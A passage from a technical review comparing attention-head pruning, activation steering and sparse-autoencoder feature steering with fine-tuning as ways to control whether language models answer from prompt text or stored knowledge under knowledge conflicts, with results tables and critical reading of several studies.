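|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| First head pruned | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| Both heads pruned | 0 | 0 |
| JuICE with β = −1 on both heads | −5.8 | 2.9 |

Without the first head's records, the second head can't find the word to copy, so nearly all its output supports the stored answer. A method that scored the second head in the intact model would have classed it as a context head and pruned it too, and the model's answers would then have been random. JuICE takes the second head's new output, which mostly supports the stored answer, and subtracts its output from the first run, which mostly supported the prompt's answer.

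Pruning only the first head would also have worked in this example. The mistake is pruning the second head based on a score that was no longer valid once the first head was removed.

Li and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce this kind of second head, which serves both sources, when a model trains on both tasks. The proof assumes a perfect first layer, a simplified form of attention and orthogonal token vectors. It does not show how common such heads are in full-sized models.

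### Accuracy with and without a conflict

Li and colleagues tested the methods on six kinds of fact: world capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. They chose the heads for PH3 and JuICE using world capitals alone. The table gives the mean percentage of correct answers. PH3 used its usual 200 examples, and "JuICE in one run" scales the same heads as JuICE without saving anything first.

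| Model | Control | No conflict | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2b | Instruction | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-2b | PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2b | JuICE in one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-2b | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Instruction | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
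| LLaMA2-7B | PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | JuICE in one run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

The "no conflict" column gives direct evidence on locality, because its prompts contain no false text. PH3 lowered Gemma-2b's accuracy there by about 17 points. Accuracy fell most on facts unlike the capitals used to select the heads, dropping from 73.0% to 33.3% on book authors but only from 94.1% to 84.3% on capitals. At least in Gemma, the pruned heads contributed to ordinary recall.

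Gemma was the exception among the six models. PH3 lowered LLaMA2-7B's clean accuracy by about two points and changed that of LLaMA3-8B, OLMo-7B, Phi-2 and StableLM 2 by at most two points in either direction. The small change in Phi-2 is weak evidence that pruning is safe, since PH3 also barely affected its answers under conflict. Given Gemma's result, a developer can't assume from one model that pruning will be safe in another.

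JuICE outperformed PH3 mostly on false passages, where it scored 4 to 50 points higher depending on the model. On false sentences, the two scored almost the same in LLaMA2-7B, and PH3 scored slightly higher in OLMo-7B.

The one-run version beat PH3 on false passages in both models in the table, which suggests that part of the gain comes from choosing heads across several kinds of conflict and scaling them rather than only deleting them. Adding the second run raised Gemma's score by another 16 points on false sentences and 21 on false passages.

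These tests also go beyond Jin and colleagues' evidence, which covered only geography. With a false sentence in the prompt, LLaMA2-7B pruned by PH3 gave the right headquarters for 74.0% of companies, close to its 75.2% with no conflict. So heads identified using capitals can work outside geography. With a false passage, the same model scored 12.1%, compared with 73.6% with JuICE. In Gemma, PH3 failed on some relations even with a single false sentence, scoring only 4.8% on book authors.

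JuICE can also make a model rely more on the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap and on four tasks that require a model to depart from familiar text, for example by completing "Better late than" with the word "early". Across the five tasks, Gemma-2b's mean accuracy rose from 45.0% to 60.0% with PH3 and 66.2% with JuICE. The biggest gain was on proverb endings, from 26.5% to 74.6%, but the researchers had used that task to choose the heads. On NQ-Swap, the task closest to answering questions from documents, context-aware decoding beat JuICE by at least 11 points in OLMo-7B, Phi-2 and StableLM 2.

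Li and colleagues give good evidence that JuICE is a better internal intervention than PH3. They did not compare JuICE with fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it can match a parameter update.

### Head sets shared across relations

Pruning may harm ordinary recall partly because the search for heads uses only one relation. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to repeat words from earlier in its prompt. For instance, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the model becomes more likely to answer Tokyo. The first sentence is true and doesn't mention China, so this is not a knowledge conflict, but the model still wrongly uses text from the prompt.

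Zheng and Shi searched for heads whose removal reduces this effect, mainly in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They attached an adjustable on-off switch to every head. Keeping the model's weights fixed, they trained all the switches together to increase the correct answer's lead over the distracting one. They ran the search separately on 19 relations, such as country and capital or animal and category, and again on a mixture of them. Each search selected 80 heads.

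The searches on single relations kept finding the same heads. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 appeared in at least one single-relation set. Pruning the mixed set was also slightly more effective on average, increasing the correct answer's lead by 1.46 times the amount the distraction had taken away, compared with 1.40 times for sets found on the relation being tested. Both figures are above 1, so pruning left the correct answer further ahead than it had been without the distraction.

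Pruning the mixed set also did less damage than pruning the single-relation sets. Zheng and Shi gave the model prompts about other relations, with no distracting sentence, and checked whether the correct answer was among its top three guesses. It was 82.9% of the time with no pruning, 84.1% with the mixed set pruned, and 78.5% on average with a single-relation set pruned. Pruning the set found on countries and capitals lowered the score to 72.2%. On a relation linking stars to constellations, pruning that same set lowered the score from 85.6% to 41.7%, while pruning the mixed set raised it slightly.

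Searching over many relations may keep methods like PH3, which Jin and colleagues also tuned on capitals, from removing heads that one relation needs for ordinary recall. A narrow search isn't always harmful, though, since JuICE used only capitals and did not reduce Gemma's mean accuracy on clean prompts.

Zheng and Shi found much less interference between prunes than Li and colleagues did. They divided the heads into a shared group, one group for each family of relations and one for each relation, then pruned the groups in different combinations. A model that added up the groups' effects explained 57.2% of the variation in the results, and allowing for interactions raised that only to 57.8%. The two findings may differ because the researchers chose heads differently. Zheng and Shi's search trained all the switches together, so it could avoid combinations that worked against each other, whereas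 Li and colleagues ranked each head alone.

The mixed set left simple spelling and translation tasks intact but still hurt performance on tasks where the model had to learn an invented mapping from examples in the prompt. On these tasks, the correct answer appeared among the model's top ten guesses 61.0% of the time, down from 66.9%.

### Blocking what a head reads

Deleting a head removes everything it does. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead tried leaving the heads in place and controlling which text they could attend to. The paper studied irrelevant text that offers no competing answer. For example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit for Berlin by 1.1.

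The JuICE experiments looked for "intrusion heads", which attended to the irrelevant text and, at the same time, gave less direct support to the correct answer, Berlin. Each head's output was split into a part P that came from the irrelevant text and a part U that came from everything else. P mostly promoted words related to computers and had almost no direct effect on Berlin, which lost support because U had become weaker. Pruning the whole head would remove the unwanted P, but also the support that remained in U.

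Kukreja and colleagues instead stopped the final token from attending to the irrelevant text in those heads. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the blocked share moves to the rest of the prompt. If a is the share that went to the blocked text, and the head's inputs are otherwise unchanged, then:

output after masking = U / (1 − a)

If a head puts 40% of its attention on the irrelevant text, masking removes P and multiplies U by about 1.67. It therefore removes the distraction and strengthens what the head takes from the question.

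The researchers chose about ten heads in each of four models, roughly 1% of the total, and excluded heads that also retrieved useful information from the prompt. They tested the mask on two sets of arithmetic problems, questions that need evidence from several Wikipedia passages, and questions about medical abstracts. Masking recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy that the models had lost to irrelevant material. Masking 20 heads, including some that also retrieved useful information, recovered only 30.5%. As with JuICE, heads that do two jobs make a broad intervention less effective.

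Restoring activations worked much better than masking them. Kukreja and colleagues recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy by replacing the last token's residual stream at one layer with its value from a run without the irrelevant text. But this requires a copy of the prompt without that text, and a developer who had one could use the model's answer to it instead. The result is useful mainly as evidence that most of the damage passes through the last token's residual stream, where an intervention could reach it.

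The mask needs no clean copy, but a developer has to specify which parts of the prompt to block because the heads don't detect irrelevant text on their own. Kukreja and colleagues also didn't test the mask on false statements about the question. It might help with those too, but a false sentence about Germany's capital introduces a competing answer that other heads may pass on.

### How much depends on the wording

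Li and colleagues tested whether JuICE still works when prompts are worded differently. They added openings such as "As we all know" or "According to the textbook" to the prompts and rewrote the false passages, but kept the same heads. LLaMA3-8B's accuracy with JuICE fell from 84.2% to 70.8% on false sentences and from 84.7% to 70.7% on false passages. This is still far above the unmodified model's accuracy, which was below 2% on the reworded conflicts, but a loss of about 14 points is hard to reconcile with their description of JuICE as "highly robust". They did not run PH3 on the reworded prompts.

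Those openings went before both the false sentence and the question, so the two still matched. The 95-point swing that Fouilhé and colleagues found in Qwen3-14B came from changing only the question. (Their abstract gives the maximum as 80 points, but the detailed results give 95.) The larger Qwen3-32B moved almost as far, from 2.1% to 95.2%. Depending on which of these questions a developer used to choose heads, they would be studying a model that almost never or almost always answers from memory. Heads that seem important with one question may have little left to change with the other.

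Unrelated text can have a large effect too. When Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens on plant-cell biology between the false sentence and the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the prompt's answer 93% of the time, up from 29% without the added text. With the biology before the false sentence, the rate was about 41%. Other models gave the prompt's answer less often when the text came between the false sentence and the question. For a 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 model, the rate fell by 39 percentage points.

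This complicates the comparison between false sentences and false passages, because passages are both longer and more persuasive. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the fluent false passages from Li and colleagues' dataset increased use of the prompt's answer in all 31 models, while unrelated text did so only in some. The content of the passages therefore probably matters, but in a model like Pythia-2.8B, length alone could produce much of the effect. Li and colleagues did not test whether the heads changed role when the extra text was irrelevant. Repeating the head measurements with neutral text of the same length would show whether the false argument or the longer prompt caused the change.

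## One direction in the activations against fine-tuning on the same task

The closest thing to a direct comparison of steering with fine-tuning comes from Minder and colleagues. They trained a model to switch between sources on command, then looked for a single direction in its activations that could replace the command.

### A task that scores both answers

Minder and colleagues designed a task called controllable context sensitivity, in which the model gets a passage, a question and an instruction either to use only the passage or to ignore it. If the passage says France's capital is London, the right answer is London under the first instruction and Paris under the second. A control that always makes the model copy from the prompt would get the second case wrong, but it would score perfectly on a test that counts only answers taken from the prompt as correct, even though it gives the developer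 no choice of source.

They scored the task by pair accuracy, which counts an example as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always follows the passage scores 0%. A model that is right 90% of the time under each instruction scores between 80% and 90%, depending on how many of its errors fall on the same examples.

Most of the passages came from BaseFakepedia, a set of fluent paragraphs that a language model wrote to support false answers, such as one describing Tehran as the bustling capital of Madagascar. These are coherent conflicts, the kind PH3 handled worst. Two other datasets require some reasoning. In one MultihopFakepedia example, London is the capital of France and Tunis is in the same country as London, so the prompt's answer to "What country is Tunis in?" is France. In the arithmetic set, the prompt might redefine 5 as 9, which changes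 (5 + 1)/2 from 3 to 5.

### Training on 2,048 examples or showing ten

Minder and colleagues adapted the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B to this task in two ways. First, they used 2,048 BaseFakepedia examples to train adapters on the attention matrices in every layer with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. Second, they left the weights unchanged and put ten solved examples in the prompt.

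On new BaseFakepedia questions, the fine-tuned model had a pair accuracy of about 90%, and the model prompted with ten examples had 88%. On MultihopFakepedia, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell only mildly, while the prompted model's fell sharply. Both did much worse on arithmetic.

Another version of the experiment replaced the instruction sentence with "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1". A model trained on the numbers could also follow the sentences, but a model trained on the sentences had difficulty with the numbers, probably because instruct models have been trained on many written instructions and none in this notation. Fine-tuning gave reliable control on familiar material, but that control depended partly on how the user expressed the request.

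### Finding the layer and the direction

To find where the fine-tuned model registers the instruction, Minder and colleagues ran it on two prompts that differed only in the instruction. They then copied attention outputs at the final token from one run into the other. Testing every combination of Llama's 32 layers would take more than four billion trials, so they used a search whose length grows only in proportion to the number of layers:

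1. Copy the outputs of more and more layers, starting from the bottom, until the other run's answer becomes highly probable somewhere in the network.
2. Drop layers from the bottom of that range until the answer disappears, which gives the smallest range that works.
3. If later layers suppress the answer again, copy their outputs too.

Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. These layers more likely carry the choice of source than the answer itself, because the prompt's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. The model apparently selects a source first and then retrieves the answer from it.

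The researchers next looked for a direction in the residual stream after layer 16, again at the final token. Let u be a vector of length 1. The matrix P = uuᵀ projects an activation h onto u, so Ph is the part of h that lies along u and (I − P)h is everything else. For two prompts that differ only in the instruction, they replaced one part and kept the rest:

patched activation = (I − P) × h from the target prompt + P × h from the source prompt

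They froze the model's weights and adjusted u by gradient descent until this replacement made the model give the source prompt's answer. They used only examples that the fine-tuned model had answered correctly under both instructions.

Once they had u, they no longer needed a second prompt. They could remove the instruction and set the component along u to a fixed number, c:

steered activation = (I − P)h + cu

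On a validation set, c = 6 worked well for the prompt's answer and c = −6 for the stored answer.

In an invented example with two dimensions instead of 4,096, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and h be (5, 0). The component of h along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so Ph is (1.8, 2.4) and the rest is (3.2, −2.4).

| Invented example | Part along u | Everything else | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (1.8, 2.4) | (3.2, −2.4) | (5, 0) |
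| Use the prompt, c = 6 | (3.6, 4.8) | (3.2, −2.4) | (6.8, 2.4) |
| Use the weights, c = −6 | (−3.6, −4.8) | (3.2, −2.4) | (−0.4, −7.2) |

This method sets the component along u to a chosen value rather than adding to it. If that value is 6, a prompt that starts at 3 and another that starts at −5 both end up at 6. Adding the same vector to both would leave them 8 apart.

The values of c do not carry over between model families. Mistral 7B needed −5 for the prompt's answer and 5 for the stored one, while Gemma-2 9B needed 150 and −100. The sign of u is arbitrary, and the size of c depends on how large a model's activations are, so a developer has to find a direction and tune c for each family.

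### How steering compared with fine-tuning

The main results are for BaseFakepedia questions:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | How the source is chosen | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuned | Written instruction | 95% |
| Instruct, fine-tuned | Steering, no instruction | 83% |
| Instruct, not fine-tuned | Steering, no instruction | 73% |
| Base, no examples | Steering, no instruction | 0% |

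(The 95% comes from the paper's steering comparison. Its comparison of datasets puts the fine-tuned model at about 90%.)

Steering the ordinary instruct model fell 22 points short of fine-tuning. It still worked much better than giving the same model the written instruction, so steering drew out an ability that the prompt alone did not.

The base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 0% because it couldn't do the task. But with ten solved examples in its prompt, steering raised its score above the steered fine-tuned model's 83% and well above its own score with written instructions. The direction seems able to select a source only once the model can produce the right kind of answer.

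Steering worked less well on a fine-tuned version of the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest this is because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model where they found the direction. If so, a developer who retrains a model may have to find the direction again.

On the other datasets, steering matched or beat written instructions in the fine-tuned instruct model, the ordinary instruct model, and the base model with ten examples. Gemma and Mistral gave similar results. For each, the researchers found a separate direction in a fine-tuned instruct model that they could also use in the ordinary instruct and base versions.

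Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy also had a correlation of 0.908 with the distance along u between the activations under the two instructions. The correlation was above 0.87 in the other two families. This suggests that models good at the task have learned to set the activations' value along u from the instruction. The correlation could have other causes, but the steering results are good evidence that this value affects the answer.

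The 73% makes steering look better than it is if the aim is to avoid training. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to find the direction, and then learned the direction by gradient descent on labelled answers. A developer who followed their method would fine-tune a model and then use a less accurate control in its place.

Both methods also worked best when the model could copy its answer from the prompt. They did better when the prompt stated (5 + 1)/2 = 7 than when it stated 5 + 1 = 8 and the model had to finish the calculation. Minder and colleagues report no test of general abilities, so their results provide little evidence about locality. The paper leaves the direction's effect on other behaviours, such as following instructions, to later work.

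### Finding a direction without fine-tuning

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, estimated a direction in the activations before doing any training. They gave the instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts in which a passage conflicted with the model's memory, and sorted them by which of the two the model followed. They then averaged the final-token activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other, which requires no gradient descent.

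They also trained the same starting model in several ways. The most effective was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another, here the reply that agrees with the passage. On 137 conflict questions that the original model could answer from memory, the share of answers from the passage was:

| Control | Answers from the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
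| Reworded prompt | 55.5% |
| Steering, strength 20 | 56.9% |
| Steering, strength 30 | 58.4% |
| DPO | 75.9% |

Steering recovered 35% to 40% of DPO's gain. It barely outperformed rewording the prompt to present the passage as someone's opinion and ask what that person thinks. Gupta and Gupta use steering to study what training changes and don't propose it as a replacement.

The results support the idea that training uses a direction the model already has. At five checkpoints during DPO, the direction stayed almost parallel to the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.968 (1 means exactly parallel). Subtracting the original direction from the DPO model reduced its passage answers to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% after adding a random vector of the same size. About half of that difference came from replies that gave both answers or neither, so subtraction also made the model less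 decisive. DPO's larger gain suggests that it does more than shift the activations by the same amount on every prompt.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used an even simpler contrast. They averaged the final-token activations for questions alone, did the same for those questions after a false passage, and took the difference between the two averages, v. They chose the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. Adding a multiple of v makes the model favour its stored answer, and subtracting one makes it favour the answer in the prompt.

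They compared this averaged direction with the learned direction from Minder and colleagues on NQ-Swap. The table shows how often each model gave the requested answer.

| Model | Stored, no control | Stored, learned | Stored, averaged | Prompt, no control | Prompt, learned | Prompt, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 50.8% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 46.1% | 56.0% |
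| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 58.6% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 60.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 52.1% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 54.6% | 60.2% |

The averaged direction did better in every case, so fine-tuning a model first may not be necessary. It also beat PH3 and JuICE at producing stored answers in all four models, though JuICE came within 4 points each time. (The paper's main table attributes each of these two methods to the other's authors, but the direction beat both.)

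In Llama, the learned direction scored far below the 73% it had reached on BaseFakepedia. Its pair accuracy on the same questions could have been at most 52.3%, because pair accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two success rates. Stricter scoring explains part of the gap, since a reply that mentions both answers counts for neither source. But the gap also shows that success on one set of conflicts is weak evidence of success on another.

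Lou and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned model, but they did test the direction they had found in Llama on NQ-Swap on other datasets, without refitting it. On the false passages from the JuICE experiments, stored answers rose from 15.8% to 83.9%. On CounterFact, they rose only from 35.7% to 38.9%. Steering toward the prompt raised Llama's score for following deliberately false retrieved documents from 62% to 82% on a set of 100 questions. It raised scores by less than 5 points on each of six other tests of retrieval, conversation memory and rule following.

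### Whether there is only one direction

Lou and colleagues derive their direction by contrasting a prompt that contains a passage with one that doesn't, so the direction might only reflect the presence of text before the question. To check, they made similar directions from passages that agreed with the model's memory and from irrelevant text. On the JuICE passages, these raised the share of stored answers from 15.9% to 72.6% and 74.0% respectively, while the direction from conflicting passages raised it to 86.5%. Conflict therefore contributes to the effect, but the direction from irrelevant text produced about four-fifths of the gain on that dataset.

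Minder and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the passage the same and changing only the instruction. Gupta and Gupta found that their direction, which separates following a passage from ignoring it, was almost perpendicular to one that marks whether a passage is present (cosine similarity 0.146). In three of four tests, steering along one direction still worked when they removed the other from the activations. This counts against Minder and colleagues' suggestion that a single fundamental subspace governs the choice, although one direction can still be a useful control.

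*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) also argues that one dimension is too few. Different kinds of interaction between stored and contextual knowledge produced overlapping values along a single direction, and separating the two contributions took at least two dimensions. However, this analysis is about what the activations contain, and a single number could still be enough to switch between two competing answers.

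Averaging is not always an adequate substitute for learning a direction. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied a related choice, between the values an object has in different settings, such as its colour in a painting. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering along hand-built directions did no better than steering along random ones. Subspaces learned by optimisation gave nearly full control with two dimensions and full control with four.

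The learned direction has failed on other tasks too. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) repeated the procedure from Minder and colleagues to try to stop models from giving the answer with the higher prior probability instead of the correct one. Steering had little effect, and changing its strength only lowered accuracy. In code generation, *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that how well a similar method worked depended heavily on the task and on which source the method favoured. A direction that determines which of two stated capitals a model outputs may not control every way training influences its output.

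### Side effects when the sources agree

Gupta and Gupta measured general abilities at a steering strength of 20. Accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 75.4% to 75.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. With 1,000 questions per test, neither drop is statistically significant, but the true loss on MMLU could still be a few points.

Lou and colleagues found clearer damage. They tested their steering without the false passage, on questions that the unsteered model always answered correctly. Steering toward memory reduced accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0% on four datasets, and steering toward the prompt reduced it to between 85.5% and 91.7%. The average loss was about 12 points in each direction.

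Steering a model toward its memory makes it forget things, probably because the steering goes too far. Adding v once moves the average conflict activation to the average for a question alone. In the transfer tests, Lou and colleagues selected multiples of 1.6 to 3.0, which go past that point. A prompt with no passage starts at that point, so steering pushes it even further past. Setting the component to a fixed value, as Minder and colleagues did, would limit this, though they did not run the same test.

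Steering can also change which replies researchers count, which distorts its measured effect. In one case, Gupta and Gupta found that scoring only the replies that settled on one answer made a 16.2-point effect look like 4.0 points. The error can also make steering look better than it is. In a table of steering strengths from Lou and colleagues, the share of stored answers on CounterFact rises from 36.1% to 48.1%, but the number of valid replies falls from 2,160 to 1,565. That is about 780 stored answers without steering and 753 with it, so the higher percentage came entirely from the drop in valid replies. But on the JuICE passages, the number of valid replies hardly changed and the gain was real.

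Fine-tuning also had side effects. Gupta and Gupta tested the fine-tuned models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several passages. After DPO, the smallest Qwen model's score was unchanged, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell by 3 points and a Llama model's fell by 9.5. Gupta and Gupta tested the steered model on MMLU and ARC instead, so their results don't show which method does less damage.

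## Steering with sparse features and shared directions

Attention heads and directions in the residual stream are large units to intervene on. A head can serve both knowledge sources, and a constant push along one direction shifts the activations for every prompt the same way. Researchers have therefore tried smaller units, down to single numbers inside one head. They have also tested how well one direction works on new kinds of conflict. In this work on knowledge conflicts, they mainly compare their methods with other interventions, decoding methods and prompts, not with fine-tuned models.

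### Sparse autoencoders and SpARE

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation, h, as a much longer list of numbers, or features, nearly all of which are zero. An encoder produces the features and a decoder rebuilds h from them. Training minimises:

(error in the rebuilt h)² + γ × (number of features that are not zero)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few features. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one concept, whereas a single number in h usually helps represent many. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers in its residual stream at each token position, and the autoencoders in these experiments turn them into about 131,000 features. Each feature's row in the decoder is a vector the same size as h, and a developer steers with the feature by adding a multiple of that row to h.

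Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) applied this to knowledge conflicts in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. Their method, SpARE, compares prompts where the model followed the passage with prompts where it followed its memory. It ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation reveals about which source the model used. For example, a hypothetical feature active in 90 of 100 replies from the passage and 10 of 100 from memory would carry 0.53 bits of information out of a possible 1, while one active in half of each group would carry none. SpARE keeps the top features that together account for a set share of the total mutual information. It then steers the model by removing the features linked to the unwanted source and adding those linked to the wanted one.

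The autoencoder may not improve much on a simpler method. Lou and colleagues compared SpARE with their averaged direction, which takes only a subtraction. They tested four models on two datasets, steering toward each source. The averaged direction did better in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the gap was never more than 5.4 points.

### Steering fewer features

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, argue that SpARE steers too many features. When they steered Gemma's features one at a time in two late layers, some single features corrected more answers than SpARE's whole set. Mutual information only measures correlation, so a feature with little effect on the answer can rank highly because a useful feature activates it.

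Their method looks for features that many others activate:

1. Take the ten features in each layer that have the highest mutual information and are more active when the model follows the passage.
2. Steer each one alone on ten examples, and record the five features in each affected layer whose activations rise most.
3. Rank the features by how many others raise them.
4. Test the top-ranked features one at a time on 200 examples, and find the layer with the most effective one.
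5. Steer the top-ranked features in that layer and the layers before it together.

This left 8 to 15 features in total, whereas SpARE can need more than 50 in a single layer. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on 200 questions from each of two datasets that alter the answers in retrieved passages, NQ-Swap and MacNoise. They used only questions on which the model originally ignored the altered passage, so the unsteered models scored below 3%. The table shows how often each control made the model give the passage's answer.

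| Model and dataset | Examples in the prompt | Context-aware decoding | SpARE | Key path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 22.8% | 8.2% | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 16.0% | 14.7% | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 13.7% | 11.5% | 69.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, MacNoise | 9.8% | 16.8% | 55.7% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MacNoise | 15.5% | 14.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MacNoise | 7.5% | 17.0% | 43.0% | 75.8% |

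The paper reports an average improvement of 18% over SpARE, a relative figure that corresponds to an absolute gain of about 10 points. More than half of that gain comes from Gemma on MacNoise, where Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's low score to a poor choice of layers. Some of the gain may therefore come from steering in better layers rather than from dropping redundant features.

The evidence on locality is stronger. On questions with no conflict, the models were right on average 99.6% of the time without steering, 96.6% with key-path steering and 84.9% with SpARE. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, SpARE cut Gemma's accuracy from 62.6% to 55.4% or 53.0%, depending on which dataset supplied the features. Gemma's accuracy stayed above 61% with key-path steering.

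The effect on MMLU scores also depends on which tokens are steered. Neither method changed the scores by more than a point when it acted only on the last token of the prompt. When steering acted on every token, scores with SpARE fell to between 23% and 30%, about the level of random guessing, and the models produced fragments of web addresses. Scores with the key-path method stayed between 60% and 67%, though Gemma lost up to 9 points.

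Zhang and colleagues then applied the same features to FaithEval, whose counterfactual passages support a false answer throughout rather than having one name swapped. They had not used any of these passages to choose the features.

| Model | No steering | SpARE, from NQ-Swap | SpARE, from MacNoise | Key path, from NQ-Swap | Key path, from MacNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.7% | 22.4% | 20.0% | 58.1% | 61.2% |
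| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 13.1% | 11.1% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.0% | 50.6% | 60.4% | 60.5% | 61.4% |

The key-path features helped every time, by 6 to 13 points. Both Llama models did much worse with SpARE than with no steering. Zhang and colleagues had to choose SpARE's settings for Llama-3.1-8B themselves, but Llama-3-8B also did much worse, even though they used the published setting for selecting features there.

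The key features seem to work partly through attention heads. Steering with Gemma's most important feature made most heads in a later layer attend more strongly to the answer in the passage. This makes sparse features more a way to change what heads attend to than an alternative to intervening on heads. The method needs an autoencoder for every layer in a continuous range, and Zhang and colleagues found no suitable set for models of 70 billion parameters or more.

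### One direction for several kinds of conflict

Lou and colleagues claim that a single direction generalises across kinds of knowledge conflict. They also ran the Llama transfer test in other models, keeping each model's direction and strength from NQ-Swap. In MemoTrap, one of the four new datasets, the model has to end a familiar phrase with an unfamiliar word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". The table gives the percentage-point rise in the share of requested answers.

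| Dataset | Requested source | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacNoise | Memory | 14 | 32 | 6 |
| JuICE passages | Memory | 68 | 65 | 25 |
| CounterFact | Memory | 3 | 29 | 14 |
| MemoTrap | Memory | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| MacNoise | Prompt | 7 | 17 | 11 |
| JuICE passages | Prompt | 9 | 22 | 1 |
| CounterFact | Prompt | 1 | 25 | 6 |
| MemoTrap | Prompt | 23 | 4 | 8 |

Steering had the intended effect in all 24 cases, which is good evidence that the direction is not specific to one dataset. But the size of the effect is hard to predict. On CounterFact, it was much larger in Gemma than in Llama. On the JuICE passages, steering raised the share of cases in which Qwen gave the stored answer by 25 points, but only to 27.4%.

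As Lou and colleagues increased the steering strength, the share of stored answers across a dataset changed smoothly, but they also found individual answers that never switched. After a passage that put Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, the model answered "Africa" at every strength, up to 3.0. Asked which ocean the *Titanic* sank in, after a passage that named Saint Petersburg, it kept giving both the passage's answer and the stored one. In other cases, it moved to a third answer. For example, when steered toward its memory on a question about the last US military draft, it never gave the stored answer, 1973, but settled on 1975, when the Vietnam War ended.

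The direction helped less on tasks that were further from a simple conflict. The largest gains were usually on RGB, which contains deliberately false retrieved documents, where scores rose by 5 to 20 points across four models. On LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether a model connects a message to an earlier conversation, Qwen's score rose from 28.2% to 45.4%. On the other five tests of retrieval, memory and rule following, no model gained as much as 5 points. A head-based method that the paper labels JuICE did worse, scoring below the unsteered model in 23 of 28 comparisons.

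A better score on these tasks doesn't show that the model had been relying on its memory. As Lou and colleagues acknowledge, it might instead have missed the relevant passage or reasoned badly about it. Their examples are also hard to interpret because they use positive steering strengths to make the model follow its documents, while in the rest of the paper positive strengths push it toward memory.

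### Deprecated functions in code

Programming creates practical knowledge conflicts because libraries change after a model's training ends. *That's Deprecated!* had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve Python problems, then told them that a function or operator in their solution no longer existed, or that the function had a new name. The models mostly kept using the old code.

To steer the models, the researchers took a difference between averages, as Lou and colleagues did, but kept only the part along one direction. A linear classifier had learned this direction to distinguish between replies from memory and replies that followed the prompt. The researchers measured success only on prompts where the model had not already used the requested source. The table shows the share of these prompts on which steering made the 8-billion-parameter model switch to that source.

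| Task | Switched to memory | Switched to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| Olympic winners | 3.8% | 24.0% |
| Code, HumanEvalPlus | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| Code, MBPPPlus | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Code, with a direction from factual questions | 25.0% | 9.2% |

On code, steering worked worst at making the model follow the prompt, which is what a developer who supplies current documentation wants. This pattern doesn't hold across model sizes, however. On MBPPPlus, the smallest model switched to the prompt 23.9% of the time and never switched to memory. Some of these percentages are also based on very few prompts. The paper's averages imply that the 26.1% is about 6 out of 23.

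Even the successful cases may not be useful, because code counts as following a deprecation notice if it avoids the old function, whether or not the program works. The abstract describes 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but in the results table it is the overall success rate for the last row.

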